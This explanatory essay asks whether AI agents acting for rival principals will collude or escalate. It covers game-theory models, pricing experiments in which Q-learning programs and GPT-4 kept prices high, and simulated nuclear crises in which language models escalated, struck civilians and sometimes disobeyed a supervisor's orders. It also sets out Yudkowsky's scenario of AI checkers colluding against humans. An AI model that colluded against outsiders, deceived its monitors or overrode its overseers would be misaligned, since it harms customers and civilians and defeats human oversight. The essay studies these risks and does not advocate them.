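# Collusion or escalation: what AI agents do when they compete for resources on behalf of rival principals

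## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions on behalf of a person, firm or state, called its principal. Principals already use AI systems in settings where they have rivals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions trading million-dollar assets and advising commanders in battle. When two rivals both delegate, their agents face each other, and both may be told to get as much money, market share or control as they can. People disagree about what such agents will then do to each other and to everyone else.

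In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, Harrington (2019) describes a hypothetical case in which two online booksellers carry the same books and shoppers can easily compare their prices. One manager, unhappy with her margins, installs a program that tries out pricing rules to find the most profitable one. The other manager does the same. Neither knows about the other's program or understands how their own works. Profits dip a little for a while, then prices on both sites climb and stay up, and both managers are pleased. Harrington leaves open how easily this could happen in a real market. The case has two principals, two agents, and book buyers who pay the higher prices. The buyers are outsiders, meaning people who are affected by the agents' behavior but are neither agents nor principals.

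The programs might instead have kept undercutting each other, which would have benefited buyers. Agents that can do more than set prices might have fought each other with lawsuits, lobbying or sabotage, and used up much of what they were competing for.

### Competition, collusion and escalation

Economists define collusion in contrast to ordinary competition. In a competitive outcome, as Harrington describes it, each firm charges the price that earns it the most profit given its rivals' prices. That price may be above cost, because some firms have enough market power to charge more without colluding.

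A competitive outcome in this sense is an example of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per agent, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. The idea applies to spending on a lawsuit as well as to prices. All the agents might still do better if they changed their choices together.

Collusion is coordination among rivals at outsiders' expense. It lasts because the others punish a member that deviates, which means breaking the arrangement for immediate gain, say by undercutting the agreed price. Harrington gives a simple scheme: charge a high price as long as every firm has always done so, and once any firm has gone lower, charge the competitive price from then on. A firm that expects its rivals to follow this rule must weigh the extra sales from undercutting them today against the high profits it would lose later. Because no court enforces the arrangement, the penalty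 has to be big enough to deter deviation, and the rivals have to find it in their own interest to carry it out. Collusion without any explicit agreement is called tacit collusion.

High prices alone don't establish collusion. If firms successfully lobbied the government for a price floor, for instance, prices would exceed the competitive level without any firm punishing another, which is why Harrington doesn't equate collusion with high prices. "Collusive-looking outcome" is a more careful name for prices or profits above the competitive level, whether or not anyone enforces them. The distinction matters when reading experiments because high prices are easier to measure than threats of punishment.

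Escalation is a sequence in which each rival answers the other with moves that use more resources, and both end up worse off than they would have been under a settlement they could have reached. A rivalry in which no settlement could have left both better off is not escalation, however bitter it is.

### Why rivals can gain together

Two agents told to maximize for rival owners can still have some interests in common. They would be pure opponents, like chess players, only if their situation were constant-sum, meaning that whatever one agent gains the others lose, so no agreement helps them all. In a constant-sum game, two agents would have nothing to collude about and no settlement they could fail to reach.

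But telling each agent to maximize its principal's resources doesn't make the game constant-sum, because the total available can vary. Two agents can increase their combined gains by taking more from outsiders or by not spending money on fighting each other, so their objectives are neither identical nor completely opposed. Hammond and colleagues think the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed in this way. A small market illustrates the gains from outsiders, and a small contest illustrates the savings from not fighting.

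### A market with two sellers

Two agents sell the same product for rival firms. Each unit costs 10 to supply. Each of 100 customers wants one unit and will pay up to 20 for it. The seller with the lower price makes all the sales, and if the prices are equal, the sellers split the customers evenly. Customers "keep" the difference between the 20 they would have paid and the price they did pay.

| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A earns | B earns | Customers keep |
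|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| 19 | 20 | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

At a shared price of 20, each seller has 50 customers and a margin of 10, so each earns 500. This is the best the pair can do, but it isn't a Nash equilibrium in a single round. Seller A can drop to 19, take the other 50 customers and earn 900. B would then want to undercut A, and prices would keep falling. If sellers can cut prices by any amount, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 10, because a seller who charged more would sell nothing and one who charged less would lose money on every unit. The price war therefore leaves each seller with 0, while customers keep 1,000. When sellers compete repeatedly, the prospect of punishment can make undercutting less attractive.

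Every row adds up to 1,000, so the market is constant-sum when the customers are included, at least as long as everyone buys. The two sellers' joint profit, however, ranges from 0 to 1,000 depending on how much they leave to the customers, so the market is not constant-sum between them. When the sellers agree on a higher price, all the money they gain comes from customers, who had no say in the agreement.

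The claim that rivals can gain together assumes that each principal wants more for itself in absolute terms, as many do. If each principal cared only about beating the other and told its agent to maximize its own profit minus the rival's, profits of 20 each and 10 each would both be worth 0 to each side. Neither would then benefit from both charging the high price. The same is true of market share when there are only two sellers, because their shares always sum to 100 percent.

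### A contest over a prize

In a contest, each side spends resources to raise its chance of winning a prize, or its share of the prize. In *The theory of contests*, Corchón gives lawsuits, wars, lobbying and bids to host the Olympic Games as examples. The standard model comes from the economist Gordon Tullock. In its simplest form, each agent's share of the prize equals its share of total spending.

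Let the prize be worth 1,000, and let agent A spend *x* while agent B spends *y*. Then A nets

1,000 × *x*/(*x* + *y*) − *x*.

One more unit of spending costs A exactly 1 and brings in about 1,000 × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² of extra prize. A does best where the two are equal:

1,000 × *y*/(*x* + *y*)² = 1.

B faces the same condition with *x* and *y* swapped, and both conditions can hold only if *x* = *y*. Putting *x* in place of *y* gives 1,000 × *x*/(4*x*²) = 1, so *x* = 250. In the Nash equilibrium each agent spends 250, receives half the prize, and nets 250. If neither had spent anything, they would also have split the prize evenly but netted 500 each, so competing uses up half the prize's value without changing how it is divided.

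If neither agent spends anything, each has a reason to start. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the smallest outlay then lifts a side's share from 50 to 100 percent. Spending 1 against a rival who spends nothing nets 999, and the rival will want to respond. Rearranging the condition above gives A's best reply to any *y* as √(1,000*y*) − *y*, and the same formula works for B. Suppose the agents take turns, each treating the other's latest figure as fixed. An opening move of 1 then leads to replies of about 31, 144, 236 and 250. Spending escalates even though each reply is the best one to the figure before it.

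As more agents compete, each spends less but the total waste grows. Under Corchón's general formula, ten equal agents competing for the same 1,000 would each spend 90, for a total of 900, and each would net 10.

The model's conclusion that peace never holds in a single round depends on success following the ratio of the two sides' spending. Hirshleifer regards this conclusion as a serious flaw, because peace does sometimes occur. In his alternative, success follows the difference in spending, so a tiny outlay gives only a tiny advantage, and a side that spends nothing can still keep something. He shows that when the prize is 100 and spending affects success weakly enough, neither side gains by starting a fight, and each keeps 50. He expects the ratio version to fit clashes under near-ideal conditions, with full information and no place to hide, and the difference version to fit clashes where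 there are refuges, information is poor and the victor tires. So the figure of 250 illustrates one kind of contest and may not hold for others.

The even split also depends on the agents being alike. Corchón calculates that a contender who values the prize more than about 2.4 times as highly as its rival does better by fighting than by accepting half. It would do better still if it got the larger share it would have won by fighting, without spending anything, but the rival would have to agree to that.

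In both examples, the two agents do better if they both hold back, but in a single round each has an incentive not to. The examples differ in where the money goes when the agents fail to hold back. When sellers undercut each other, their lost profit goes to customers, so an agreement that moves the sellers from 0 to 500 each is a cartel. The 500 spent on the contest benefits nobody, assuming the spending has no useful by-product, so an agreement that moves the contestants from 250 to 500 each can be a plain improvement.

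That assumption about by-products can fail. Corchón separates contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from contests that produce something valuable, such as research and development, which a government might sensibly subsidize. If rival agents agreed to stop spending on research, they would save money at outsiders' expense. Escalation can also happen in the market. If the sellers pushed their prices below 10 to drive each other out, both would lose money by continuing, and the price war would be costlier than ordinary competition.

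### How the pieces fit together

Hammond and colleagues sort failures among AI agents by whether people want the agents to cooperate and how far the agents' goals overlap. Miscoordination is failure among agents with the same goal. In one of their experiments, two language models trained on different countries' driving rules failed to clear a path for emergency vehicles in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without that training. Conflict is any outcome among agents with partly opposed goals that could be improved for one agent without making it worse for another. Collusion is cooperation where people want competition. Agents of rival principals don't have the same goal, so the main concerns here are conflict and collusion. Hammond and colleagues use both terms more broadly than escalation and collusion are defined above. Their conflict includes the gradual depletion of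 a shared fishery, and their collusion includes unwanted cooperation among agents that were never rivals.

In this scheme, whether an outcome looks like a failure depends on whose wants are counted. If only the sellers' earnings count, pricing at cost looks like a failure, because both could have earned 500. If the customers count too, no price change can help a seller without hurting a buyer.

Neither failure requires a defective agent. Hammond and colleagues note that agents can each be faithful to their own principal and still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge. The booksellers' programs also did what their managers bought them to do.

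Predictions about what capable agents will do in such situations fall into three camps. The first expects agents to find the arrangement that benefits them most as a group, keep to it, and take what they can from everyone outside it. The second expects them to fight, because neither side can trust the other to hold back, and to waste much of what they are fighting over. The third expects most of their dealings to remain ordinary competition, without lasting cartels or ruinous fights.

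## The case that rival agents will collude

The prediction that rival agents will collude rests on four premises:

1. Coordination pays the agents more than rivalry does.
2. Capable agents can find terms that suit them all and can check whether the others keep to them.
3. Outsiders have no seat at the table, so they can neither block the arrangement nor bargain for a share of it.
4. Principals who profit from the arrangement have little reason to object.

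If all four conditions hold, agents told to gather as many resources as they can will tend to work together to take them from outsiders, and the people best placed to stop the agents will prefer not to.

Coordination is clearly profitable in a market like the two-seller example, but agents may not be able to achieve it by themselves. Rivals that never communicate still have to settle on a price level and a division of the profit, and each has to expect the other to respond to a price cut. Most of the research is about whether agents can do this, but the argument depends equally on the premises about outsiders and principals. Even if agents formed a cartel, customers might break it by bringing in a new seller, and principals might break it for fear of prosecution.

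### Collusion for the principals and against them

Agents can collude while serving their principals faithfully, as the programs in Harrington's bookseller case do. But agents with goals of their own might also collude against their principals. The principals would then have good reason to object, so this version of the argument needs a different final premise, that they cannot see the collusion or cannot stop it.

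Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone, argues against the proposal to set AIs against each other so that each keeps the other honest. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs for danger. Unknown to their makers, the designer wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design. If the checker can confirm this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it does better by approving the design than by raising the alarm. People cannot join the bargain because they cannot reason reliably about the code of such systems. Yudkowsky therefore expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

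A cartel depends on the threat of punishment in later rounds, whereas the checker only has to know that one promise is binding.

*A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, argues that AIs could ally against people even if they couldn't read each other's code, though it accepts code reading as a plausible route to trust between them. It opposes the hope that AIs with no loyalty to each other would betray each other as readily as they would betray humans, which would leave humans some control.

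Nobody has tested either claim, since both concern superhuman systems with hidden goals. Shared expertise and frequent contact don't produce a conspiracy by themselves. Prosecutors and defence lawyers speak the same jargon and deal with each other far more often than their clients do, yet the courts mostly work. If Yudkowsky is right, AIs would differ from the lawyers because they could verify promises that everyone else has to take on trust.

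### Programs that learned to keep prices high

For agents that do serve their principals, the evidence comes from economics and starts with much simpler software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated market in which two programs set prices against each other. The firms' products differ a little, so a price cut wins some but not all of the rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge about 1.92.

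The programs used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error which action is most profitable in each situation. Here, a situation is the pair of prices that the two firms charged in the previous round. Each program keeps a table with a row for each of the 225 possible pairs and a column for each of the 15 prices it can charge next, which makes 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation. The discount factor δ is 0.95, so each round's profit counts 95% as much as the previous round's.

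In every round the program looks up the row for the latest pair of prices. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it picks at random to gather information, and these random picks become rarer as the session goes on. Once it observes its profit for the round, it updates the cell it used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × highest estimate in the next row)

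The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. It is 0.15 in the experiment that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely. Nothing in the procedure refers to cooperation or punishment.

To measure the outcome, the authors computed a profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 when the firms earn only competitive profits and 1 when they earn as much as a monopolist would. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, each run for 1,000 sessions, Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. In the case examined closely, it was 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory studies with human sellers often found tacit collusion between two sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four, though some later studies found more.

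To test whether prices stayed high only because the programs had failed to discover that undercutting pays, Calvano and colleagues waited until prices had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both continue with the rules they had learned. In sessions that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its price by about 13 percent in the next round, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the first program's discounted profits by 3 to 4 percent, and across all sessions such cuts were unprofitable more than 95 percent of the time.

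After small price cuts, both programs dropped their prices below the level of the original cut before returning to the old price. Programs that were just drifting back to the old price would be unlikely to do that, but it makes sense as punishment for the cut.

Profits fell when the conditions that collusion needs were removed. Programs without memory of past prices can't punish, and they earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When δ was lowered to 0.35, so that the future counted for little, the profit gain fell to 16 percent.

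All this is good evidence that coordination is profitable, and that even simple programs can find terms and enforce them without communicating. But with middling settings, the programs needed 850,000 rounds on average to settle down, which would take about 97 years at one price change an hour. Prices did begin to rise much earlier.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Researchers don't know when each station adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices and found that most came around that time. A simple before-and-after comparison could still be misleading, because a station that expects higher margins may be more likely to buy the software. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which influence what a station does but are less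 likely to reflect conditions at that station.

In a working-paper version of the study, Assad and coauthors estimate that adopting the software raised margins by 9 percent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins didn't change when one station adopted the software but rose by 28 percent when both did. This pattern fits weaker competition better than it fits improved demand prediction alone, which should have raised margins at stations without competitors too.

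The study also suggests that coordination is profitable in a real market, since margins rose even though motorists could shop around. It cannot show how the stations kept margins up, because nobody could force a station to cut its price and then observe how its rival responded. The stations' software also may not have been independent. Harrington (2024) notes that many of them used the same supplier, a2i Systems, and Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss collusion among firms that adopt a supplier's software. If the software was not independent, the supplier would have done some of the coordinating that, according to the argument, rival agents would do themselves. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the original study, conclude cautiously that adoption "may have softened competition".

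### Language models and two ways of asking for profit

Language models come already trained, so they don't need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put them into the same simulated market. In each round, an agent saw up to 100 past rounds of prices along with its own sales and profits, wrote notes for its next turn, and set a price. It didn't know the demand formula or whether its rival was a computer, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. The main runs used OpenAI's GPT-4, the only one of five models that reliably found the best price in a preliminary test without a competitor.

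The experiment compared two prompts that both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and asked the agent to explore many pricing strategies. Prompt P1 added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability." Prompt P2 instead encouraged "possibly risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and included a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold." Neither prompt mentioned collusion or retaliation.

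Each prompt had 21 runs of 300 rounds, with both firms using the same prompt. Over the last 50 rounds, P2 agents charged 1.69 on average, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Their profit gain works out at about 55 percent on Calvano and colleagues' scale. P1 agents charged considerably more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. The reminder in P2 didn't teach the agents anything new, since fresh agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting usually sells more. The wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to.

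Wording also mattered in auctions between two bidders. When agents were reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, they often bid well below what the item was worth to them, at the auctioneer's expense. They bid away nearly all their profit when reminded instead that higher bids win more often.

These results bear most directly on whether agents can find terms on which to collude. GPT-4 reached high prices in 300 rounds, without prior practice in the market or instructions to collude. Agents can also coordinate on things other than price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents chose how much of several products to supply and ended up dividing the market between them.

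How high prices go depends on the model. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 runs with GPT-5.2, a much newer OpenAI model, and found an average price of 1.79 and a profit gain of about 43 percent. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) used the same design with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model. P1 again led to higher prices than P2, and 76 percent of P1 runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent above the monopoly price. The average price under P2 was below the competitive level. So whether customers pay more or less than the competitive price can depend on which model a firm buys and how it words the prompt.

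### Plans to avoid a price war

Because the agents wrote down their plans, Fish and colleagues could look for the reasons behind the high prices. The plans contained 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. Using an automated measure of meaning, they classified 221 of these as being about avoiding a price war rather than starting one. About 60 percent of those came from P1 agents.

A model's written plans may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested whether they did. They went back to an early round of a finished run, replaced the agent's plans with a sentence about either avoiding a price war or undercutting, deleted its other notes, and asked for a price again. The sentences about avoiding a price war raised prices by 0.039 on average, and those about undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small next to the gap of about 0.45 between the competitive and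 monopoly prices, and deleting the notes may have contributed to them. But because the two kinds of sentence moved prices in opposite directions, the content of the plans probably mattered. Worry about price wars seems to be one cause of the high prices, though on this evidence it can't account for most of the gap.

Under P1, a rival's price cut of 1 predicted that an agent would cut its own price by about 0.10 in the next round, compared with 0.02 under P2. This is consistent with agents punishing price cuts, but Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that prices also move together between firms that only maximize their current profit.

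If the threat of later punishment keeps prices up, less patient agents should charge lower prices, as the Q-learning programs did. But when Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to say that "profit received sooner is always preferred to profit received later," the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685, and agents became more likely to write about price wars. The researchers speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, drew more attention to it. A simpler explanation is that they didn't specify how strong the preference should be, and an agent that only slightly prefers early profit would still have good reason to avoid a price war.

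### Customers and principals

In the simulations, a formula that turns prices into sales represents the customers. They can buy less when prices rise, but they can't complain to a regulator or invite in another seller. The experiments therefore assume, without testing, that outsiders can't intervene. The petrol study comes closer to testing this because its customers were real, but it doesn't show what would happen if they organized or the authorities stepped in.

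The experiments also leave out principals who could see the results and react. Fish and colleagues do suggest how a principal might profit from collusion without choosing it. When they asked ChatGPT whether its pricing help would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it answered no. A merchant could accept that answer in good faith, use the model, and earn higher profits. So the argument that agents will collude requires only that principals don't investigate. Prosecutors may give them a reason to investigate. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told a 2026 conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

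Principals may also object out of self-interest. When Fish and colleagues paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent, both charged more than the competitive price, but the P2 agent charged less than its rival and earned more. The P1 agent's principal still benefited from high prices but lost business to a firm whose agent had a more aggressive prompt. A principal who noticed this might well rewrite its own agent's prompt.

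## The case that rival agents will escalate

The argument for escalation is that in many rivalries each side has a reason to make the next move, even though both know that fighting is expensive. For example, a principal that makes its agent more aggressive to win back customers gives its rival a reason to do the same.

One objection to this argument is that fighting uses up part of what the rivals want, so they should do better by agreeing in advance on roughly the division that a fight would produce. Fearon (1995) posed this puzzle about states in *Rationalist explanations for war* and showed that, under very broad conditions, there are settlements that rational states would all prefer to the risks and losses of fighting.

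Suppose two agents, A and B, want a prize worth 1,000. If they fight, A has a 60 percent chance of winning, and each side spends 100. Fighting is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to A and 0.4 × 1,000 − 100 = 300 to B. Any division that gives A between 500 and 700 leaves both at least as well off as fighting. The range is 200 wide because the fight would use up 200 in total. If they fight anyway, something must have kept them from agreeing to a division in that range.

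### Three reasons to fight anyway

One obstacle is private information. Each side knows more than its rival about its own strength and willingness to fight, and each has a motive to exaggerate them. A would settle for less if it thought B was strong, so it discounts B's claims of strength, even when they are true. A must choose between an offer that B will almost certainly accept and a harsher one that a strong B would refuse. The harsher offer can be the better gamble, even though it sometimes leads to a fight. If both sides overrate their chances of winning, there may be no division that both would accept.

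Rivals may also be unable to commit to a deal. Suppose B is growing, so that A's chance of winning a fight will fall from 60 to 20 percent next year, and that B can reopen any deal before the prize pays out. A can get 500 by fighting now. If A waits, it can keep at most 300, because B could get 700 by fighting next year. B would promise A 550 to avoid a fight now, since the remaining 450 is more than the 300 B expects from fighting. But next year B will do better by breaking the promise. A foresees this and attacks, although both would prefer a binding promise. The same problem arises in the contest where two agents each spend 250 to split a prize of 1,000, because neither can commit to spending nothing.

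The third obstacle is a prize that the rivals cannot divide, such as a holy site or a single exclusive contract. They could draw lots for it, and a draw that gave A a 60 percent chance would be worth 600 to A and 400 to B, 100 more than each would expect from fighting. But the loser would have nothing and could still fight. For this reason, Powell (2006) argues that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. Fearon gives indivisibility less weight than the other two obstacles, and counts "essentially just two mechanisms" that can explain war between rational states.

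In *War Is in the Error Term*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. He compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin landed heads. So two agents that have secrets, or can't commit to a deal, may still not fight.

### Would more capable agents avoid this?

More capable agents might solve these problems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* considers this possibility for AGIs, meaning AI systems with general abilities at least comparable to people's. An AGI might let its rival inspect a copy of it, which could reveal its strength and commitments. Two AGIs might also jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

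Clifton gives three reasons to doubt that this will always work. Agents may become able to start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect each other or redesign themselves. Even an agent that could make itself transparent might fall dangerously behind while doing so. And some systems may be too complex for a rival to verify, if the only way to learn how they would act is to run simulations that require a lot of computing power. The first two reasons apply mainly to the early years of advanced AI, while the third could persist. Clifton adds that even honest agents that can make binding promises may each commit to demands that turn out to be incompatible.

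The argument shows that capable agents can still fight, but not how often they would. It also assumes that agents maximize expected utility, which may be a poor description of current language models.

Agents could also be less averse to conflict than people are. Clifton describes an agent that cares only about harming its rival, and another that would rather punish its rival forever than accept less than it wants. He thinks such extreme cases are quite unlikely, but milder versions could still matter. Suppose A and B each count every unit the other gains as a loss of half a unit to themselves. A will now refuse anything below about 567, and B will refuse to give A more than about 633. The range of deals both would accept has shrunk from 200 to about 67, so a smaller mistake can cause a fight.

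Clifton suggests that training could produce such preferences. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can gain by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponent's.

Even agents without spite could undervalue peace, because an agent told only to maximize its principal's resources has no reason to count damage to outsiders. If bystanders bore half the losses from the fight, each side would lose 50 instead of 100, and the range of deals both sides prefer to fighting would be 100 wide instead of 200. The agents would then have less reason to avoid a fight that destroys just as much as before.

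### Simulated military crises

Rivera and colleagues (2024) put five language models in charge of imaginary states in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. The models could negotiate trade agreements, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that all five showed statistically significant escalation early on, some of it sudden and hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and violent or nuclear actions were rare outliers.

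Later studies found similar tendencies in newer models. Fujimoto and Benz report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 of them and found that better reasoning didn't remove the risk, and that models sometimes disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three models. All three attacked civilian targets, and the average score for simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. These studies changed the games or the measures as well as the models, so they extend the original finding more than they replicate it.

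In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against each other in simulated nuclear crises. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had better nuclear forces and the other had a larger army.

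On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 actions that Payne had scored from −95 (complete surrender) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). A score of 0 meant returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, 80 meant a full-scale conventional assault, and 450 meant a limited nuclear strike. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. Once a side reached the nuclear levels, an accident had a 5 to 15 percent chance on each turn of pushing its action one to three steps higher, and the rival would not know it was an accident.

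Both sides at least threatened to use nuclear weapons in almost every game. Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games, but he counts any action ranked 450 or higher as tactical nuclear use. Two of those actions, ranked 850 and 950, are only threats, so actual strikes may have occurred in fewer games.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer, occurring three times. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that accidents caused two of the three. In those two games, GPT-5.2 had chosen 725 and 950, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000. The games then ended immediately, so the model had no turn to explain what had happened. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

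Payne examined 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" and found that the rival de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. At low levels of escalation, Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 percent of the time. But when it acted at the middle levels, which include a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced 70 percent of the time.

No model chose any of the eight concessions, not even a symbolic one. When the models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. The most accommodating action they took was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of actions.

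### What deadlines did

Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and twelve had to end within 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two conditions. The wins below exclude games between copies of the same model.

| Model | Wins, no deadline | Wins, deadline | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
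| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

One deadline game closely resembles a fight between agents told to gather resources. Two states were competing for the last accessible deposits of rare earth minerals, and whichever controlled more territory after turn 15 would get them all. GPT-5.2 was behind Claude on the last turn, and Claude predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", chose a limited nuclear strike, and won.

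The deadline games also had different stories from the others, some of them much more alarming. In one, each leader was told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that hesitation meant annihilation. Payne accepts that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the story's. The minerals game makes the deadline a more plausible cause, since GPT-5.2 went nuclear there without facing annihilation. But a last-turn strike also made sense under the rules, because the rival had no turn left to retaliate.

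### Did the game reward escalation?

A February 2026 preprint with 21 games is limited evidence, and its design also raises some doubts. *AI goes nuclear* (2026), a news report, says a senior researcher at the policy institute RAND asked whether the simulation itself encouraged escalation.

The scoring rules suggest that the game rewarded escalation. On each turn, territory moved toward the side that had chosen the higher-ranked action, by an amount that depended on the gap between the two actions. Fighting wore down both armies, but territory decided the winner, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. Threats at 850 and 950 counted only as 350 until either side had crossed the nuclear threshold, so a side could make its gravest threats count in full by crossing it.

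Territory was constant-sum, so no settlement could have improved both scores. The game therefore can't show that agents pass up a deal both would prefer, which is the behavior at issue in Fearon's puzzle. The lack of concessions is also less surprising because a concession would usually have given territory to the rival. In several scenarios, the agents were also warned that a leader who backed down would lose allies or invite challenges around the world, which gave them another reason not to concede.

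The rules can't explain everything, however, because the same rules produced a ruinous fight between some agents and a long standoff between others. GPT-5.2 held back in the open-ended games and lost every one it played against another model. When it played a copy of itself in a dispute watched by both sides' allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns.

The models may also have been repeating ideas from their training data. *The Models Learned Escalation From Us* (2026), a blog post, asks what such games reveal about the strategic literature and institutions that shaped the models. The training data includes Cold War writing that treats small nuclear weapons as usable, which Payne offers as one possible reason the models used them readily.

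Payne replies to the charge that he primed the models with a Cold War setting. He argues that a familiar setting lets models draw on relevant knowledge, that each model played both sides, and that the models behaved very differently in the same setting. Those differences show that the setting alone didn't determine what the models did, but it could still have contributed to behavior all three shared, such as the refusal to concede. Having each model play both sides doesn't rule this out, because both sides were in the same kind of crisis.

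In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play out a dispute over Greenland in 3,604 games, taking the roles of the United States, Denmark, Greenland and others. All eight escalated more when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. When the prompt instead stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination, escalation in the English-language games fell back to near its usual level. Escalation in these games therefore depends partly on how the prompt describes the situation, much as the wording of a prompt changed the prices that GPT-4 charged.

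Payne's games had no human players for comparison, which makes it harder to tell how much of the aggression comes from the models themselves. But he cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who gave models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

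### From states to agents that gather resources

Payne doesn't expect anyone to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. He told Axios that militaries already use such systems to advise human strategists, who can reject the advice. An agent that bids, sues or moves money for a firm may act with less supervision, though it can usually do less harm.

States also have motives that an agent told only to gather resources may lack. Payne's prompts gave the leaders a concern for prestige, and one leader also cared about his personal legacy. But an agent without these motives might still fight over something small to discourage future challengers. In one of Payne's games, Claude justified a large nuclear escalation by warning that otherwise "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve." A firm's agent could apply the same reasoning to a patent suit.

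Some of Fearon's causes apply to such agents more than others. Indivisible prizes should cause fewer fights, because rivals can split money or use it to compensate whoever goes without the prize. The minerals game ruled this out by giving everything to one winner. Some real contracts and licenses also go to a single winner, but real bidders can sometimes form a joint venture.

Commitment is also easier where a court will enforce the deal. Two firms can settle a lawsuit or license a patent and expect the agreement to hold, but no court can reliably make states keep a treaty. Agents that want to stop sabotaging each other are closer to the position of states, because neither principal can easily ask a judge to enforce a secret truce over illegal acts.

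Private information is the cause of conflict between states that applies most directly to agents, since it requires neither national pride nor the absence of courts. An agent negotiating a patent dispute for a firm knows the firm's budget and the weak points in its evidence. Revealing them could lead to a worse settlement, so the agent has a reason to bluff even when both firms would save money by staying out of court.

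## The case that most rivalry stays ordinary competition

Gartzke's point that the conditions for war don't make war likely applies to cartels too. A cartel lasts only if its members agree on terms, notice cheating and punish it. For a fight to become ruinous, rivals must keep missing every settlement open to them, even as their losses mount. If neither happens, rivals continue to compete in the ordinary way.

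### Drexler's argument that collusion is fragile

Eric Drexler disputes the prediction, which Yudkowsky shares, that AIs set to check each other would collude against people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that people can easily avoid such collusion among systems that answer questions.

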